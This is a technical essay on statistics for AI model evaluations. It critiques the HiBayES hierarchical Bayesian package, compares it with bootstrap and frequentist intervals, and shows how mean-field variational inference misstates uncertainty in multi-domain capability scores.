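The package fits the model with NUTS in NumPyro, a Python library for Bayesian modelling. By default it runs four chains in parallel on four processor cores. Each chain takes 2,000 warm-up draws, which only tune the sampler, and then keeps 2,000 to 4,000 more. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking for an R-hat close to 1 and few or no *divergences*, which are points where the numerical error along the particle's path becomes too large, often in the neck of a funnel. They also recommend an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws per chain, for example 4,000, which is ten times the minimum from Vehtari and colleagues.

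### Two domains and four benchmarks

The first use case covers one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its posterior mean was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

Luettgau and colleagues point out that the paired t-test needs the same number of results in both domains, so an analyst would have to pad one list or discard data from the other. This is a weak argument against conventional statistics, because the coding and reasoning questions are not paired and an ordinary two-sample test accepts unequal numbers of results. With the rounded figures above, that test gives a statistic of about 25, so the domains clearly differ.

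As HiBayES argues, a plain average over all 8,025 items misrepresents overall performance. That average is 78% because reasoning has more than five times as many items as coding, whereas the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. But simply averaging the two domain scores also weights them equally, and gives 65.5% with a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either way. The hierarchical interval is much wider and spans both domains, because the model treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a population of domains and estimates the mean of that population. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about untested domains, but the narrower one is appropriate if the claim is only about coding and reasoning.

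The second use case splits the domains into benchmarks and adds GPT-4o. The coding benchmarks are MBPP (257 items) and DS-1000 (1,000 items), and the reasoning benchmarks are BoolQ (3,270) and RACE-H (3,498). GPT-4o did better than Claude on DS-1000, with an interval of 47% to 53% against 34% to 40%, and on BoolQ, with 80% to 83% against 75% to 78%. The t-tests had already found both differences, with statistics of 6.02 and 5.18. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for practitioners, the hierarchical model's advantage here is that it gives a more nuanced account of the size and uncertainty of the differences.

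Given these figures, there is also a problem with the 47% for coding in the first use case. If Claude passed about 37% of DS-1000, it must have scored roughly 85% on MBPP. DS-1000 pulls the coding average down to 47% because it supplies four fifths of the items, and weighting the two benchmarks equally would give about 61%. The first model corrects for unequal numbers of items between domains, but not between benchmarks within a domain.

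### Are conventional error bars too narrow?

In both use cases, Luettgau and colleagues plot the posterior intervals next to conventional standard errors. They observe that the standard errors are much narrower and warn that this could lead to overconfidence. But one standard error either way covers only about 68% of a normal distribution, while their posterior intervals cover 95%. A fair comparison multiplies the standard error by 1.96:

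| Result | Items | HiBayES 95% interval | Score ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, coding | 1,257 | 44–49% | 44.2–49.8% |
| Claude, reasoning | 6,768 | 83–85% | 83.1–84.9% |
| Claude, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 34–40% | 34.0–40.0% |
| GPT-4o, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 47–53% | 46.9–53.1% |
| Claude, BoolQ | 3,270 | 75–78% | 75.0–78.0% |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 3,270 | 80–83% | 80.2–82.8% |

(For DS-1000 and BoolQ, the last column uses the midpoint of the HiBayES interval as the score.) The two methods agree almost exactly. With a thousand items in a group, the group's own data determine its estimate, and partial pooling barely changes it. Readers do misinterpret standard-error bars, but plotting 95% intervals fixes this without a hierarchical model.

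### Overlapping intervals and equal performance

Luettgau and colleagues also use the intervals to compare models. They conclude that two models differ if their intervals don't overlap, and that the models perform equally if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A partial overlap is inconclusive. They present the rule for equal performance as a great advantage over significance tests, which can't show that there is no difference even when they fail to find one.

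The rule for equality is wrong because it makes a finding of equality more likely when one model is tested on fewer questions. Suppose model A scores 70% on 8,000 questions, with an interval from 69% to 71%, and model B scores 69% on 100 questions, with an interval from 60% to 78%. A's interval lies inside B's, so the rule would declare the models equal. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points in B's favour to 10 points in A's, and the probability that the models are within 2 points of each other is only about 33%.

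The right quantity for comparing two models is the posterior of the difference between their success rates. Subtracting one model's success rate from the other's in every draw of a sampled fit gives draws from this posterior. To argue that the models are equal, the evaluator chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and reports the share of draws in which the difference falls within it. Classical equivalence tests also use such a margin, so evidence for equality isn't exclusive to Bayesian methods.

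Checking whether intervals overlap can also miss real differences. When two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only if the scores are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero once they are more than 2.77 apart. Between these two values, a reader who relies on overlap would treat a fairly clear difference as inconclusive.

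In the second use case, both models answered the same questions, but the binomial counts don't record which questions each model got right, so the fit treats their results as independent. If two models with similar scores have a correlation of 0.5 between their results on the same question, a paired analysis like the one in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* would reduce the standard error of the difference by 29%. A Bayesian model could also use the pairing, but it would need a difficulty parameter for each of the 8,025 questions.

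### GAIA, and tasks that models always pass or always fail

Sampling is more useful in the third use case, which tests how reasoning effort affects four models on GAIA's 165 tasks. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini ran at up to four levels of effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without extended reasoning. The plan was ten repeats per task and model, but the 11,650 results were very unevenly spread, with 4,664 for o3-mini and only 789 for GPT-4.5-preview, fewer than five per task.

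On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial model with a smooth formula for the success rate can't reproduce this pattern well, so Luettgau and colleagues use a *beta-binomial* model. The log-odds of the expected success rate p are a sum of effects for the AI model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task. The actual success rate θ then varies around p:

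θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

A large φ keeps θ close to p, while a small φ pushes it towards 0 or 1. For n repeats, the variance of the number of successes is the binomial variance, n p(1 − p), multiplied by [1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1)]. With ten repeats and φ = 1, this factor is 5.5. The excess over the binomial variance is called *overdispersion*.

The beta-binomial model had a better WAIC than the binomial model. The equations for both models contain a task effect, although Luettgau and colleagues explain the difference by saying that only the beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate. The Beta distribution adds variation that the sum of effects can't produce, for instance when o1 always solves a task that o3-mini never solves, even though o3-mini does as well as o1 on similar tasks.

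They also read the comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the beta-binomial model, which included effort, beat a null model that did not. But the null model was binomial, so the two models also differ in how they treat overdispersion. A clean test would compare two beta-binomial models that differ only in whether they include effort.

The effort estimates are more informative. More effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval included zero. Judging whether effort helps o1 less on hard tasks than on easy ones again requires the posterior of the difference. For the two models that ran at only one level of effort, the intervals around zero mostly reflect the prior, since the data contain no information about what more effort would do.

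### How much overdispersion matters

Later work confirms that repeated runs are often far from independent. In the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74 with the more detailed prompt.

Part of that correlation exists because some problems are harder than others. A *Rasch model* accounts for this by setting the log-odds of success to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek combine a hierarchical Rasch model with the beta-binomial distribution, so that a single parameter κ, which plays the role of φ, captures any remaining excess variation. They tested it on the AIME 2025 maths problems and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The extension fitted both much better. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents, with a rank correlation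 of at least 0.995, but showed that standard approaches substantially underestimate the uncertainty. An evaluator could therefore use the simpler model to rank agents, but not to judge whether two agents really differ.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tools can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, supports the same choice of model. Its analysis used four NUTS chains, each with 1,000 warm-up and 1,000 retained draws, and compared models by *expected log predictive density*, an estimate of how well a model predicts data left out of the fit. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored −1,769 and the binomial one −1,924, a difference of 155 with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong tools from weak ones brought no improvement.

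Binomial intervals can fail badly when the repeated results are grades from a language model that acts as a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines how often such judges accept wrong answers, in 42 settings across two benchmarks. The binomial intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels in none of the 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals, which allow for overdispersion, did much better but still fell short of 95% coverage. They contained the rate in 90% of the settings on VerifyBench, where they were about twelve times as wide as the binomial intervals, and in 57% on the harder VerifyBench-Hard.

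For agents, there is also the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted Bayesian hierarchical models to results from 22 agent benchmarks, including GAIA. They express the reliability of a ranking of models, for n_t tasks and n_a scaffolds, as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n_t + σ²_MA/n_a + (π²/3)/(n_t n_a))

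Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_TM measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and σ²_MA measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. The constant π²/3 is the variance of a single pass or fail on the log-odds scale. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²_MA/n_a. In these data, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval from runs with a single scaffold leaves out the uncertainty due to σ²_MA, even if the sampler has converged.

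### Hierarchical models against bootstraps

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without a prior, by repeatedly drawing new data sets from the observed data with replacement and recalculating the score. An item-level bootstrap draws individual items, while a cluster bootstrap draws whole groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares these two bootstraps with naive confidence intervals and hierarchical Bayesian models, and adds all its models to the HiBayES package. Methods that ignored the groups gave biased estimates, which could lead to false claims of a difference between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the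 amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

A cluster bootstrap performs poorly when there are few groups. With two domains, for example, about half of the resampled data sets contain the same domain twice.

Stable estimates are useful only if they are also accurate, and a strong prior can produce stability by itself. In the second HiBayES use case, the prior gives 95% probability to a σ_s below 0.2. Suppose a model gets 80% of the items right on a new 20-item benchmark, and the domain average is 60%. With σ_s at 0.1, the estimate for the new benchmark drops to about 61%, and it would barely change if the model had scored 70% or 90%. The actual spread in that use case is far larger than the prior implies, since Claude's scores of roughly 85% on MBPP and 37% on DS-1000 are more than two units apart in log-odds. The prior doesn't matter much with a thousand items, but it can have a large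 effect with fewer than 20 data points, and HiBayES is also meant for evaluations that small. Simulations with known success rates would show whether stable intervals also have the right coverage.

### The frequentist alternative

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes the most detailed case for simpler methods and introduces the software package evalstats. Evalstats chooses its methods based on their performance in simulations with fewer than 100 items. For a single pass rate, it uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the normal approximation in small samples. To compare two models on the same pass-or-fail items, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted normal interval for the paired difference. In the simulations, this interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than a Bayesian method for paired data, and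 it was much faster to compute.

Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and on paired pass-or-fail data no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model on 20 items each. The commonly used percentile bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws instead of 95%. With corrected Bonett–Price intervals for all 28 pairs of prompts, at least one interval missed its true difference in only 0.6% of draws. However, with these intervals, 20 items were almost never enough to rule out even the worst prompt, while 80 items were enough 97% of the time.

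Arawjo considers a fully Bayesian version of evalstats an exciting direction but gives several reasons for not building one yet. Priors can be hard for users to specify, some of the Bayesian intervals in the simulations were too wide, many Bayesian methods need heavier computation such as MCMC, and part of the intended audience expects frequentist results. Evalstats does already use a Bayesian interval for differences between ratings on a scale.

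The two packages differ most when data are very scarce. evalstats reports no statistics below 15 items, while HiBayES returns a posterior for any number of items, relying more on its prior and on data from related groups when there are few. The result is useful if the groups are similar but misleading otherwise. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a hierarchical model makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Partial pooling reduces false positives by pulling extreme results towards the average, but unlike a formal correction, it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate across 28 comparisons.

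Frequentist methods can also handle nested data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a bootstrap for agents that operate a computer. It resamples scenarios within each app, then configurations, then repeated runs. The paper warns that resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives formulas that carry the uncertainty from samples up to instances and scenarios. Both methods work well for averages, but a regression model with partial pooling is a more natural fit for questions like the one in the GAIA study, which concerns the effect of effort for each model and difficulty level with unequal numbers of runs.

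### Where sampling is already affordable

Luettgau and colleagues don't report run times, and neither does the comparison with bootstraps give any in its summary of results.

The size of the models gives a rough estimate of the run time. The second use case has 18 unknowns and only eight counts, because the likelihood depends on the number of correct answers in each group, not on the individual answers. Four chains of 6,000 draws should therefore take seconds on a laptop, and ten times as many questions would hardly increase the time.

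The GAIA model has about 200 unknowns and up to 1,650 counts, one for each combination of task, model and effort level. If every draw takes 63 gradient steps, the four chains together compute about 1.5 million gradients, which probably takes minutes on four cores. For larger models, HiBayES's *Getting Started* guide describes an optional installation that runs the fit on a graphics processor. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, so avoiding a few minutes of computation with a variational fit would save almost nothing.

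Sampling takes more computation when the model describes individual items. Giving every question in the second use case its own difficulty would raise the number of unknowns from 18 to more than 8,000 and replace the eight counts with 16,050 separate answers. The joint model that Hardy and colleagues use for nine agent benchmarks has roughly 22,000 effects, most of them for combinations of a task and a model. One long sampling run may still be acceptable at that size, but the computing time adds up quickly if the model has to be refitted repeatedly.

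## An overall score from eight domains: how mean-field inference misstates variance

Mean-field variational inference would make refitting a hierarchical model repeatedly take much less computation, but it treats the model's unknowns as independent when they aren't. When the posterior is a normal distribution, a simple formula gives the resulting error. For an overall score from eight domains, the reported standard deviation can be less than half of the correct one or only about a tenth too small, depending on how the analyst writes the same model.

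### The variance with everything else held fixed

Suppose the posterior is normal with covariance matrix C. The inverse, A = C⁻¹, is the *precision matrix*. If a mean-field normal q has the correct means and variances v₁, v₂ and so on, its divergence from the posterior is

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ Σᵢ (Aᵢᵢ vᵢ − log vᵢ) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives

vᵢ = 1/Aᵢᵢ

For a normal distribution, 1/Aᵢᵢ is the variance that unknown i would have if all the other unknowns were known exactly. The true variance also includes the uncertainty from not knowing them. The mean-field variance is therefore never too large for a normal posterior with any number of unknowns, as Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*. It is correct only for an unknown uncorrelated with all the others, as *Beyond prediction* (2015) notes. More data may not help, because the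 posterior can approach a normal distribution and still have strong correlations.

The means are much more reliable than the variances, even for some posteriors that aren't normal. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that mean-field means are very close to the exact posterior means in a class of models with hidden variables. A mean-field fit can therefore give an accurate score with a badly wrong interval.

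### Eight domains and a capability threshold

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI model for a dangerous capability in eight domains. Let y_j be the observed log-odds of success in domain j, θ_j the true log-odds and μ the overall level:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, s²), θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

The prior on μ is flat. The measurement error s is 0.4, the value for 25 tasks per domain with a pass rate near 50%. The spread between domains, τ, is 0.2, and we assume for now that the evaluator knows it.

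Each y_j varies around μ with variance s² + τ², so the exact posterior standard deviation of μ is √((s² + τ²)/8), or 0.158.

In the centred form, the unknowns are μ and the eight θ_j. If the θ_j were known, the test results would add no information about μ, and the only uncertainty about μ would come from having eight domains with spread τ. Mean-field inference therefore gives μ a standard deviation of √(τ²/8), or 0.071.

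In the non-centred form, the unknowns are μ and the deviations u_j = θ_j − μ. If the evaluator knew the deviations, they could subtract them from the results, leaving only measurement error. Mean-field inference reports a standard deviation for μ of √(s²/8), or 0.141.

Suppose the overall estimate is −0.2, which corresponds to a pass rate of 45%, and the developer must add safeguards unless there is at least a 95% probability that the overall level is below 50%.

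| Method | Standard deviation of μ | 95% interval as a pass rate | Probability of exceeding 50% | Coverage of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.158 | 37.5–52.7% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Mean-field, centred | 0.071 | 41.6–48.5% | 0.2% | 62% |
| Mean-field, non-centred | 0.141 | 38.3–51.9% | 7.9% | 92% |

An evaluator would require safeguards under the exact posterior or the non-centred fit, but would clear the model with great confidence under the centred fit, even though all three have the same mean. Giordano and colleagues note that analysts typically decide by how many posterior standard deviations the mean lies from a decision threshold. Here the mean is 1.3 standard deviations from the threshold under the exact posterior and 2.8 under the centred fit.

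The evaluator might instead care only about these eight domains, which is closer to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The exact standard deviation of their average is 0.141. The centred fit gives 0.063, which is too small, and the non-centred fit gives 0.155, which is too large. The non-centred fit therefore understates the uncertainty about domains in general but overstates it for these eight.

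### Which form works better depends on the data

Mean-field inference gives τ²/(s² + τ²) of the true variance of μ in the centred form and s²/(s² + τ²) in the non-centred form. In the example these fractions are 0.2 and 0.8. They add up to one, so the better form gives at least half of the true variance, or about 71% of the true standard deviation.

With 400 tasks per domain instead of 25, s falls to 0.1 and the two fractions swap. The exact standard deviation is then 0.079, compared with 0.071 from the centred form and 0.035 from the non-centred form. Samplers also do better with the centred form when the data are informative, as Tan (2018) recalls in *Use of model reparametrization to improve variational Bayes*.

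HiBayES uses the non-centred form, which is fine for its NUTS sampler. But if someone replaced NUTS with mean-field inference to speed the package up, the estimated standard deviation of μ wouldn't depend on τ, so the interval would stay the same width however much the domains differed. With 1,000 tasks per domain and τ still at 0.2, the interval would be only 30% of the correct width.

Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023), in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, prove a more general version of this result. Mixed models are regressions with effects for groups, and the paper writes them in non-centred form. It measures accuracy by the smallest ratio of approximate to true variance among all weighted sums of the effects. In the eight-domain example, the paper's upper bound on this ratio is 0.55 with 25 tasks per domain and 0.11 with 400. The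 bound goes to zero as the data per group grow, so even a very large data set does not prevent mean-field inference from understating variance.

They also prove that the usual algorithm, which updates one block of unknowns at a time, needs a number of iterations roughly proportional to the inverse of this ratio, so the worse the approximation, the more slowly the algorithm converges. Slow convergence is therefore a warning sign that the intervals may be inaccurate, at least for this algorithm and a normal posterior.

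Goplerud and colleagues propose keeping some of the dependence. In the eight-domain model, letting μ depend on the deviations makes the approximation exact when s and τ are known. The same change works for a complete table in which every AI model attempts every item, if the results are normally distributed and the variances are fixed. For nested groups, such as benchmarks within domains, they recommend also keeping the dependence on any effect that has others nested inside it, which takes more computation per iteration.

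Another option lies between the two forms. Tan and Nott (2012), in *Variational Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Partially Noncentered Parametrizations*, replace θ_j by θ_j − Wμ, where W = 0 is the centred form and W = 1 the non-centred one. The mean-field variance of μ is then

1 / ( 8 [ (1 − W)²/τ² + W²/s² ] )

At W = s²/(s² + τ²), which is 0.8 here, this equals 0.025, the exact variance. Because of partial pooling, the estimate of θ_j would be 0.2 y_j + 0.8 μ if μ were known, so subtracting 0.8 μ from θ_j removes its dependence on μ. The algorithm also converges in one iteration at this W. With pass-or-fail data, the best W depends on the unknown success rates, so it has to be approximated, and domains with different numbers of tasks need different values.

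The ELBO can help to choose between the two forms because they describe the same model and so have the same evidence. With 25 tasks per domain, the ELBO is 0.69 higher for the non-centred form. But Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) warn against such comparisons in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, because the joint density may be known only up to a constant that changes with the form. The comparison is safe only if the software keeps every constant.

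### Averages are too certain and differences too uncertain

The error can reverse when we compare AI models. Suppose two models take the same test, and the difficulty of its items is uncertain. If the items are harder than assumed, both models are more able than they seem, so their abilities are positively correlated in the posterior. Let each ability have a variance of 1 and their correlation be 0.8.

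The diagonal entries of the precision matrix are 1/(1 − 0.8²), so mean-field inference gives each ability a variance of 0.36. This makes the standard deviation of the average of the two abilities 0.42, when the correct value is 0.95. The standard deviation of their difference comes out as 0.85 instead of 0.63.

If the first model's estimated ability is 1.4 higher than the second's, the correct 95% interval for the difference is 0.16 to 2.64, which excludes zero, so the first model is clearly better. The mean-field interval is −0.26 to 3.06, which includes zero. An evaluator using mean-field inference would miss a real difference and be far too sure of the models' general level.

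The ratio of mean-field to exact variance is 0.2 for the average and 1.8 for the difference. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* proves that such ratios average exactly 1 over the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance, which here are the average and the difference. So if mean-field inference understates the variance in one of these directions, it must overstate it in another.

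The overstatement is much milder with more models. For n abilities that all have a correlation of ε with each other, Margossian and Saul derive a mean-field variance of

(1 − ε)(1 + (n − 1)ε) / (1 + (n − 2)ε)

times the true one. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.22. The standard deviation of the difference between any two models is then only 5% too large, because the overstatement is spread over nine independent contrasts. But the standard deviation of the overall average is only 16% of the correct value, and each model's own interval has less than half the correct width. A leaderboard fitted this way would be reasonable for comparing models, but not for judging whether any of them has crossed a fixed threshold.

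The KL divergence may barely reflect this problem. As n grows in this example, the divergence per unknown goes to zero, while each variance stays too small by a factor approaching 1 − ε. An approximation can therefore be close by the measure that variational inference minimises and still misstate every interval an evaluator reports.

Minimising another divergence cannot solve this within the mean-field family. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that when the unknowns are correlated, an approximation without correlations can match at most one of the individual variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of uncertainty. For a normal posterior, standard variational inference matches the diagonal of the precision matrix. Minimising KL(p ‖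 q) would instead match the individual variances, giving each of the two models its correct variance of 1. The difference between the models would then have a standard deviation of 1.41, which is more than twice the correct value and a larger error than standard variational inference makes. A fix for comparisons must also recover the correlations. The linear response correction does this exactly for normal posteriors.

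Mean-field variances are right in some settings. According to *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), they should be correct in linear regression if the sum of the squared couplings between coefficients is small compared with the number of coefficients, and the design matrix has a bounded spectral norm. The paper attributes earlier reports of understated variances to examples that violate these conditions. But even when the sum is relatively small, the variance can be understated for a single unknown that is coupled to all the others, like μ in the centred form. With 100 domains instead of eight, the average coupling would be much weaker, but the centred form would still give only a fifth of the variance of μ.

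### When the spread between domains is unknown

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate τ from the same eight results, so the posterior is no longer normal. In the centred form it is shaped like a funnel, wide where τ is large and narrow where τ is near zero, and this shape also makes sampling difficult.

Any normal approximation, even a full-rank one, fits this funnel poorly, because a normal distribution has the same conditional width at every value of log τ. *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. The non-centred form, now with each deviation written as τ times a standard normal variable, reduces the problem when the data are weak.

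A Laplace approximation at the joint peak fails in the centred form. The density of the eight θ_j contains the factor 1/τ⁸, so it grows without limit if all the θ_j equal μ and τ goes to zero. Unless the prior prevents this, the peak is at zero spread between domains, even if the results are evidence of some spread.

Mean-field inference can push τ in either direction. For a fixed τ, the highest possible ELBO is the log evidence for that τ minus the remaining KL divergence. In the eight-domain model, this divergence is the logarithm of the true standard deviation of μ divided by the mean-field one. Choosing τ by the ELBO therefore means maximising the evidence multiplied by an unwanted factor:

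- centred form: τ/√(s² + τ²)
- non-centred form: s/√(s² + τ²)

The centred factor is zero at τ = 0 and grows with τ, which raises the estimate of τ. The non-centred factor is largest at τ = 0, which lowers the estimate. Suppose the eight results have a sample variance of 0.20. The evidence alone then peaks at τ = 0.20, the centred ELBO at 0.32 and the non-centred ELBO at 0.12.

This changes the estimates for single domains through partial pooling. If the overall level is still 45% and one domain has an observed pass rate of 65%, that domain's pooled estimate is 49.0% with τ at 0.20, 52.7% with τ from the centred fit, and 46.7% with τ from the non-centred fit. If the safety threshold is 50%, only the centred fit would put this domain above it.

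The estimated spread, τ, can also collapse to zero, which gives every domain the same score and hides any that stands out. In this example, the non-centred ELBO peaks at τ = 0 whenever the sample variance is below 0.183, which happens in 51% of data sets if the true τ is 0.2. The exact evidence also peaks at zero in 41% of data sets, so most of the problem comes from using a single best value of τ with only eight domains. A sampler avoids this problem by averaging over all plausible values of τ. The centred ELBO never peaks at zero, even if the domains are identical.

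A mean-field fit usually gives log τ its own normal distribution instead of a single value, but the same biases appear. Yao and colleagues applied ADVI to a standard test case with the same structure, which estimates the effects of a treatment at eight schools. The centred fit overestimated τ, which made the posterior standard deviations of all eight school effects too large. The non-centred fit underestimated τ but was much closer to the exact posterior overall. Its Pareto k was 0.64, while the centred fit's was 1.00. Yao and colleagues treat a fit as unreliable when k is above 0.7.

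Margossian and Saul also tested mean-field ADVI on non-normal posteriors, using long sampling runs to estimate most of the correct variances. In the non-centred eight-schools model, some individual variances were too large, but the average variance across the unknowns was too small in all six of their test cases. The proof that mean-field variances are never too large therefore doesn't extend to hierarchical models with an unknown τ, although the variances still tend to be too small.

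Adjusting W can't remove the funnel, because it only shifts each θ_j by a multiple of μ, while the funnel arises because the width of θ_j's distribution changes with τ. Tan's method also rescales each θ_j. It subtracts the mean that θ_j would have if μ and τ were known, then divides by the corresponding standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the new unknowns are exactly independent of μ and τ, and only the weaker dependence between μ and τ remains. For pass-or-fail data, Tan has to approximate the mean and standard deviation, so the new unknowns still depend somewhat on μ and τ.

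Software can also choose the form. *Automatic Reparameterisation of Probabilistic Programs* (2019) uses variational inference to search a continuous range of forms that includes the non-centred one. Across the models tested, the automatic strategies did at least as well as the best fixed form, so an evaluator would not need to know in advance how informative each domain's data are.

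## Variational and sampled fits compared on clustered regressions

The formulas for normal posteriors imply that a mean-field fit can estimate averages well and still get their uncertainty wrong. Parra-Aldana and Sosa fitted the same regression models to real data with Gibbs sampling, coordinate-ascent variational inference and stochastic variational inference. The variational fits took a tiny fraction of the time Gibbs sampling did and mostly recovered the same coefficients and clusters. But their intervals were narrower in the clustered models, and some of their scores for comparing models were very inaccurate.

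### One coordinate-ascent update

Gibbs sampling is an older MCMC method. It divides the unknowns into blocks and redraws one block at a time from its exact distribution given the current values of the others. Coordinate ascent cycles through blocks in the same way, but it updates a distribution for each block instead of drawing a value. With the other blocks held fixed, the best distribution for block j is

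q(θ_j) ∝ exp( E₋ⱼ[ log p(y, θ) ] )

where E₋ⱼ is an average over the current distributions of all the other blocks. No update can lower the ELBO, so the algorithm repeats the cycle until the ELBO stops rising.

Suppose ten scores average 50, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 90. The unknowns are the true mean β, with a flat prior, and the variance σ², with a prior proportional to 1/σ².

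1. Start by treating β as known to be 50. The best distribution for σ² is then an inverse gamma distribution with shape 10/2 = 5 and scale 90/2 = 45, and the average of 1/σ² under it is 5/45, or 0.111.
2. Given that average, the best distribution for β is normal with mean 50 and variance 1/(10 × 0.111) = 0.90.
3. Because β is now uncertain, the expected sum of squared deviations rises to 90 + 10 × 0.90 = 99. The scale for σ² becomes 49.5, and the variance of β becomes 0.99.
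4. The next cycle gives 0.999, and the variance settles at 1.

The exact posterior for β is a t distribution with the same centre and scale as the variational fit but heavier tails. Its 95% interval runs from 47.7 to 52.3. The variational interval runs from 48.0 to 52.0, which is 13% narrower. With 150 scores, the difference would be less than 1%.

Each step has a formula because the priors are conjugate to a normal likelihood. This conjugacy is lost when pass-or-fail data are modelled in log-odds. Goplerud and colleagues restore it by adding an auxiliary Pólya–Gamma variable for every observation, which makes the log-likelihood quadratic in the effects. Their variational family treats these variables as independent of the effects, which is a further approximation.

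The stochastic version computes each update from a random subset of the groups, scaled up to represent all of them. Since this is noisy, it moves the shared parameters only part of the way:

new value = (1 − ρ_t) × old value + ρ_t × proposed value

The step size ρ_t shrinks over time. This saves computation when there are too many groups to process at every step.

### Linear regression, where the fits agree

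Parra-Aldana and Sosa first regressed petal length on sepal length for the 150 flowers in the Iris data set. Gibbs sampling took 21.2 seconds, and coordinate ascent variational inference took 1.0 second. The WAIC, an estimate of predictive accuracy (lower is better), was 160.06 with sampling and 160.26 with variational inference. The credible regions for the intercept and slope overlapped almost completely.

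This agreement is weak evidence about the errors that correlations cause, because the variational fit kept the intercept and slope in one block with a full covariance matrix. It assumed independence only between the coefficients and the error variance, which are almost unrelated in this posterior.

The result is very different if every coefficient gets its own block. In *Variational predictive resampling*, Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) fitted linear regressions this way to simulated data whose design made the coefficients strongly correlated in the posterior. Coverage was well below the intended 90% and worsened as they added predictors. A "mean-field" fit can therefore be nearly exact or poor, so an evaluator needs to know which unknowns share a block.

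Parra-Aldana and Sosa also ran six simulations with 50 to 1,000 observations and two or three coefficients. Sampling took between 11 and 15 seconds, and variational inference took less than one second. The "coverage" they report for each simulation is the share of the three or four parameters in a single data set whose 95% intervals contain the true value. Across the six simulations, 21 of 21 intervals contained the true value for sampling and 20 of 21 for variational inference. A method with only 90% true coverage would still reach at least 20 of 21 more than a third of the time, assuming independent intervals. Measuring coverage properly requires many simulated data sets from the same setting.

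The run times are also hard to interpret, because twenty times as much data lengthened the sampling runs by only 7% to 9%. Most of the time was probably fixed overhead from looping through thousands of draws. Neither method is necessary for a model this simple, since the coefficients have an exact normal posterior once σ² is fixed, so a grid of values for σ² is enough.

### Groups that fall into clusters

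The second model is closer to evaluation data because its observations come in groups. Each group belongs to one of K clusters, and all groups in a cluster share the same regression coefficients and error variance. In AI evaluation, the groups could be benchmarks that fall into a few types, with model size affecting scores differently in each type. Parra-Aldana and Sosa also define the ordinary hierarchical regression, in which every group has its own coefficients. It is the closest of their models to HiBayES, but unfortunately they report no fits of it.

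They fitted the clustered model to simulated and real data. The simulated data had 15 groups of 20 observations in three well-separated clusters. The real data were measurements of soil nitrogen and plant size from 24 farms, with five observations per farm. They also report the deviance information criterion (DIC), another score for which lower is better.

| Data | Method | Time (seconds) | WAIC | DIC | Mean squared error |
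|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Gibbs sampling | 466 | 1,453.3 | 1,453.7 | 8.0 |
| Simulated | Coordinate ascent | 0.2 | 1,453.3 | 1,453.6 | 8.0 |
| Simulated | Stochastic | 0.02 | 1,983.8 | 2,028.8 | 11.3 |
| Farms | Gibbs sampling | 3,039 | 570.3 | 583.6 | 30.7 |
| Farms | Coordinate ascent | 0.02 | 574.1 | 579.0 | 6.3 |
| Farms | Stochastic | 3.8 | 615.3 | 624.5 | 5.9 |

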